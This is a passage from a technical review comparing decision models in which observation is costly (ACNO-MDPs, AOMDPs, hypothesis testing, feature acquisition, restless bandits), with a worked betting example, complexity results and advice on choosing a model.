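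An AOMDP can represent an ACNO-MDP if the designer adds a marker to the visible state that records each measurement and lowers the next reward by a fixed amount. An ACNO-MDP can't represent every AOMDP. In the example of the user who deletes an app after two surveys in a row, no fixed penalty per survey leads to the right schedule.

Hypothesis testing is a POMDP in which tests don't change the state and the final action is to choose an answer. Minimising the number of tests plus $L$ times the chance of error gives the same decisions as maximising the chance of being right minus $1/L$ per test. Active feature acquisition can represent repeated runs of a noisy test by treating each run as a separate feature, even though acquiring the same feature twice reveals nothing new.

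Aronsson and colleagues point out that when features are independent given the label, the agent needs to remember only which features it has acquired and how likely each label now is. If it can run the same yes-or-no test up to twenty times, for example, it needs to distinguish only 231 combinations of the number of tests run and the number of "yes" results, rather than 3.5 billion possible lists of results.

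The loss function determines how closely feature acquisition resembles a problem that rewards certainty. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true label, the agent's expected reward for stopping is exactly the negative entropy of its belief. The agent then has a belief-dependent reward that it receives once, at the end. A surveillance robot, by contrast, earns its reward at every step, so it matters how soon it becomes certain.

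An active bandit is a monitored MDP with a single environment state and a monitor that responds on request. The two frameworks differ mainly in how they score the agent, since only bandit regret counts what the agent loses while it learns.

### When advice equals observation

Veiga and Renoux describe models in which the agent asks a person about some feature of the environment. The answer is a measurement of the state, even though a human provides it. In a policy query, by contrast, the agent asks what to do.

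Telling the agent the state and advising it what to do help equally with the present decision if the expert can see the state, the state determines the best action, and the agent knows the model. The agent could then work out the advice from the state. If it doesn't know the model, the state isn't enough to choose an action. For example, the delivery robot may know exactly where it is but not whether the shortcut ruins the floor. The first condition fails in Doshi-Velez and colleagues' work, where the expert can't see the state.

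Even when all three conditions hold, knowing the state can be more useful for later decisions than knowing which action to take now. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look the same. In both it should go forward now, but at the end it should turn left in one and right in the other. Observing the state once settles both decisions. The advice "go forward" settles only the first, so the robot has to ask again at the turn. Krale and colleagues say that results for policy queries cannot easily be compared with their results for measurements.

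### One bet, nine agents

The two-state bet shows how much the choice of model matters. The state is A with probability 0.8, a correct bet earns 1, and the agent can use a 70% accurate test up to twice before betting. The last column gives each agent's winnings minus 0.015 per test, whether or not the agent's objective includes that deduction.

| Agent | Tests it takes | Average number | Bets won | Winnings after 0.015 per test |
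|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, planning ahead | One, then another if the first says B | 1.38 | 82.6% | 0.805 |
| Combined model, looking one test ahead | None | 0 | 80.0% | 0.800 |
| Budget of one test per bet | None | 0 | 80.0% | 0.800 |
| Budget of one test per bet on average | The first agent's plan, on 72% of bets | 1 | 81.9% | 0.804 |
| Budget of one test, chosen by entropy | One | 1 | 80.0% | 0.785 |
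| Expert query, Bayes-risk rule | One | 1 | 70.0% | 0.685 |
| Hypothesis testing, error penalty of 67 tests | One, then another if the first says B | 1.38 | 82.6% | 0.805 |
| Hypothesis testing, 99% certainty required | Two | 2 | 82.6% | 0.796 |
| Entropy reward of 1 per bit | Two | 2 | 82.6% | 0.796 |

The first and seventh agents behave identically because a penalty of 67 tests is equivalent to a price of 0.015 per test. The budgets differ because a single test can never change the bet. An agent with an average budget can skip testing on some bets and save those tests for others, where it may need two.

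For the expert query, A and B serve as two candidate models, and the expert recommends the right bet 70% of the time. Betting on A carries a risk of 0.2, which is more than the price of asking, so the agent asks and follows the advice. If the expert answers "B", the agent's own weights are still 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B, but the rule requires it to bet on B. Under this rule, asking is worthwhile only if the expert is right more than 81.5% of the time.

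The agent that must be 99% certain ignores the price of tests, and two tests cannot make it certain enough. Without a limit on tests, it would take 11.8 on average. The first agent would also take more, 5.7 on average, stopping when A leads by two results or B by five. This would raise its winnings to 0.869. The cap on tests therefore matters more here than the choice between most of the models.

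### How hard the problems are

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies the planning problem by what the agent can see. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time if the agent sees the state, but the problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing. With partial observations over a finite number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In this partially observed case, even unlimited computation in advance most likely would not let an agent act optimally with only a quick calculation at each step.

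The combined model, the ACNO-MDP, covers both ends of this range as the penalty for observing varies. With no penalty, it is an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. In a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an observation can raise the agent's total reward by at most $H$. If the penalty is larger than that, the agent never observes, and the problem becomes planning with no observations, which is NP-complete.

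Planning with no observations is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, as *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) notes. No algorithm can determine in every case whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) credits the result for probabilistic planning to Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999). A combined model with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty above 1 for each observation contains this problem.

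Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proves that the problem is undecidable even with seven states and four actions. The proof starts from a puzzle known to be undecidable, which asks whether one can choose a sequence from several given pairs of words so that the first words, joined together, spell the same string as the second words. Each action adds one pair to the sequence. The belief consists of real numbers, whose digits can store both strings however long they grow, and the probability of the goal exceeds 1/7 only if the strings match. With six actions, the problem is undecidable even if the transition probabilities are fixed and only the initial belief varies.

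Discounting makes approximation possible, because distant rewards hardly count. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, all the rewards after step 149 add up to less than 0.01. A planner could in principle compare all sequences of 149 actions, but with two actions available at each step there are about $7\times10^{44}$ of them. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* points out that distant rewards do matter to a long-run average, which makes it harder to analyse.

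### What special structure buys back

In an ACNO-MDP, exact observations let the planner limit the number of blind steps with a known bound on the resulting loss. This advantage shrinks as each observation subtracts more from the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, Kapoor and Nair's general bound guarantees an error below 0.01 for a limit of 90 blind steps if each observation subtracts 0.05. If each subtracts 1, the limit must be 149, the same as for planning with no observations. In an AOMDP, exact observations still make learning easier.

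In hypothesis testing and feature acquisition, the truth is fixed, so earlier results stay valid, but planning is still hard. Aronsson and colleagues cite a proof that choosing features optimally is intractable even if the agent knows all the probabilities and the features are independent given the label. The problem is tractable in some cases, such as chains, where each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. Greedy rules have a performance guarantee when additional observations have diminishing returns.

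Treating patients separately makes the collapsing bandit easier to compute. With 200 patients and 360 possible beliefs each, the Whittle index requires 72,000 values, while a joint plan would have to cover about $10^{511}$ combinations. However, the resulting plan is not guaranteed to be optimal. Choosing sensors greedily similarly reduces a robot's computation. With 12 drones, it evaluates at most 78 additions instead of 4,096 sets, but its guarantee covers entropy and not reward.

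In a monitored MDP, the agent sees the state, so once it has learned the rewards it faces an ordinary MDP. An active bandit is simpler still, since the agent has no state to plan for and must choose only how many queries to make and on which arms. Policy queries move the hard calculation to the expert, who still has to solve the POMDP. Belief-dependent rewards don't make the problem easier, because an ordinary POMDP is the special case in which the reward is linear in the belief. But if the reward is convex, planners can still use methods that rely on a convex value function.

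### Whether published results can be compared

Researchers often use the same names for different tasks. With a penalty of 0.05 for gathering information, Nam and colleagues' best method earned 0.740 on one sepsis task, and Kapoor and Nair's earned 0.742 on another. The figures are close by coincidence, since the first task also rewards each step that a patient stays in hospital, while the second rewards only survival. Yin and colleagues' sepsis task uses a third set of rewards.

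Comparing results can be misleading even on the same map, because one paper may discount returns and another may not. Krale and colleagues report a return of 1.00 on the deterministic 4 × 4 frozen lake, where the goal is six moves away. With their discount factor of 0.95, the highest possible discounted return is 0.77, so the reported returns must be undiscounted. Kapoor and Nair report returns discounted at 0.9. On fully slippery ice with no penalty for looking, the best return is about 0.82 undiscounted and about 0.07 discounted at 0.9. A penalty of 0.05 is therefore 6% of the best undiscounted return but over 70% of the best discounted one.

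A more useful measure would be the gap between the best return with free looks and the best return with none. On the slippery lake at a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan without looking that Kapoor and Nair found earns about 0.023, so the gap is about 0.046. A penalty of 0.05 for a single look is larger than that gap. In the two-state bet, the gap is 0.2.

The baselines differ too. Kapoor and Nair gave every planner the true model, whereas Krale and colleagues' agents had to learn it, so "act-then-measure" refers to a planner in the first set of results and a learning algorithm in the second. Some results also depend on adaptations, such as the changes to observe-before-planning and the rescaled rewards for SARSOP. Others leave out the measurements an agent makes during training.

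Researchers in feature acquisition have done the most to make results comparable. Schütz and colleagues found that methods had mostly been tested in isolation, with inconsistent datasets, network designs or acquisition costs. Their benchmark uses a shared classifier, so a method that predicts better isn't mistaken for one that chooses features better. For the other frameworks, the safest evidence still comes from comparisons within a single paper that give each method the same costs and the same knowledge of the model.

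### Choosing a model for a real problem

- If someone else will use the information, reward the agent for correct guesses about the facts that person needs.
- If the truth is fixed, use hypothesis testing when the agent can repeat noisy tests, and active feature acquisition when each test is worth buying only once.
- If the state changes and a look reveals it exactly, use an ACNO-MDP. With noisy sensors, use a general POMDP.
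- If looking changes what happens later, use an AOMDP, unless every look does the same total damage. A fixed price is then enough.
- If one action both helps and reveals, and many people or machines compete for it, use a restless bandit.
- If the agent sees the state but not its reward, use a monitored MDP, or an active bandit when its actions have no lasting effects.
- If the agent doesn't know what people want but can ask them what to do, use policy queries.
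- If a limit applies to the whole task, add the remaining measurements to the state. A price can replace the limit only if it applies on average.

The bridge engineer from the first section could need several of these frameworks. The ACNO-MDP fits a single bridge that decays at a known rate and has inspections that reveal its exact condition, with the cost of closing the bridge included in the cost of each inspection. If the inspector has to drill into the concrete and weakens it, the problem becomes an AOMDP. If a crew can visit only 10 of 200 bridges a month and repairs whatever damage it finds on each visit, the problem is a restless bandit.
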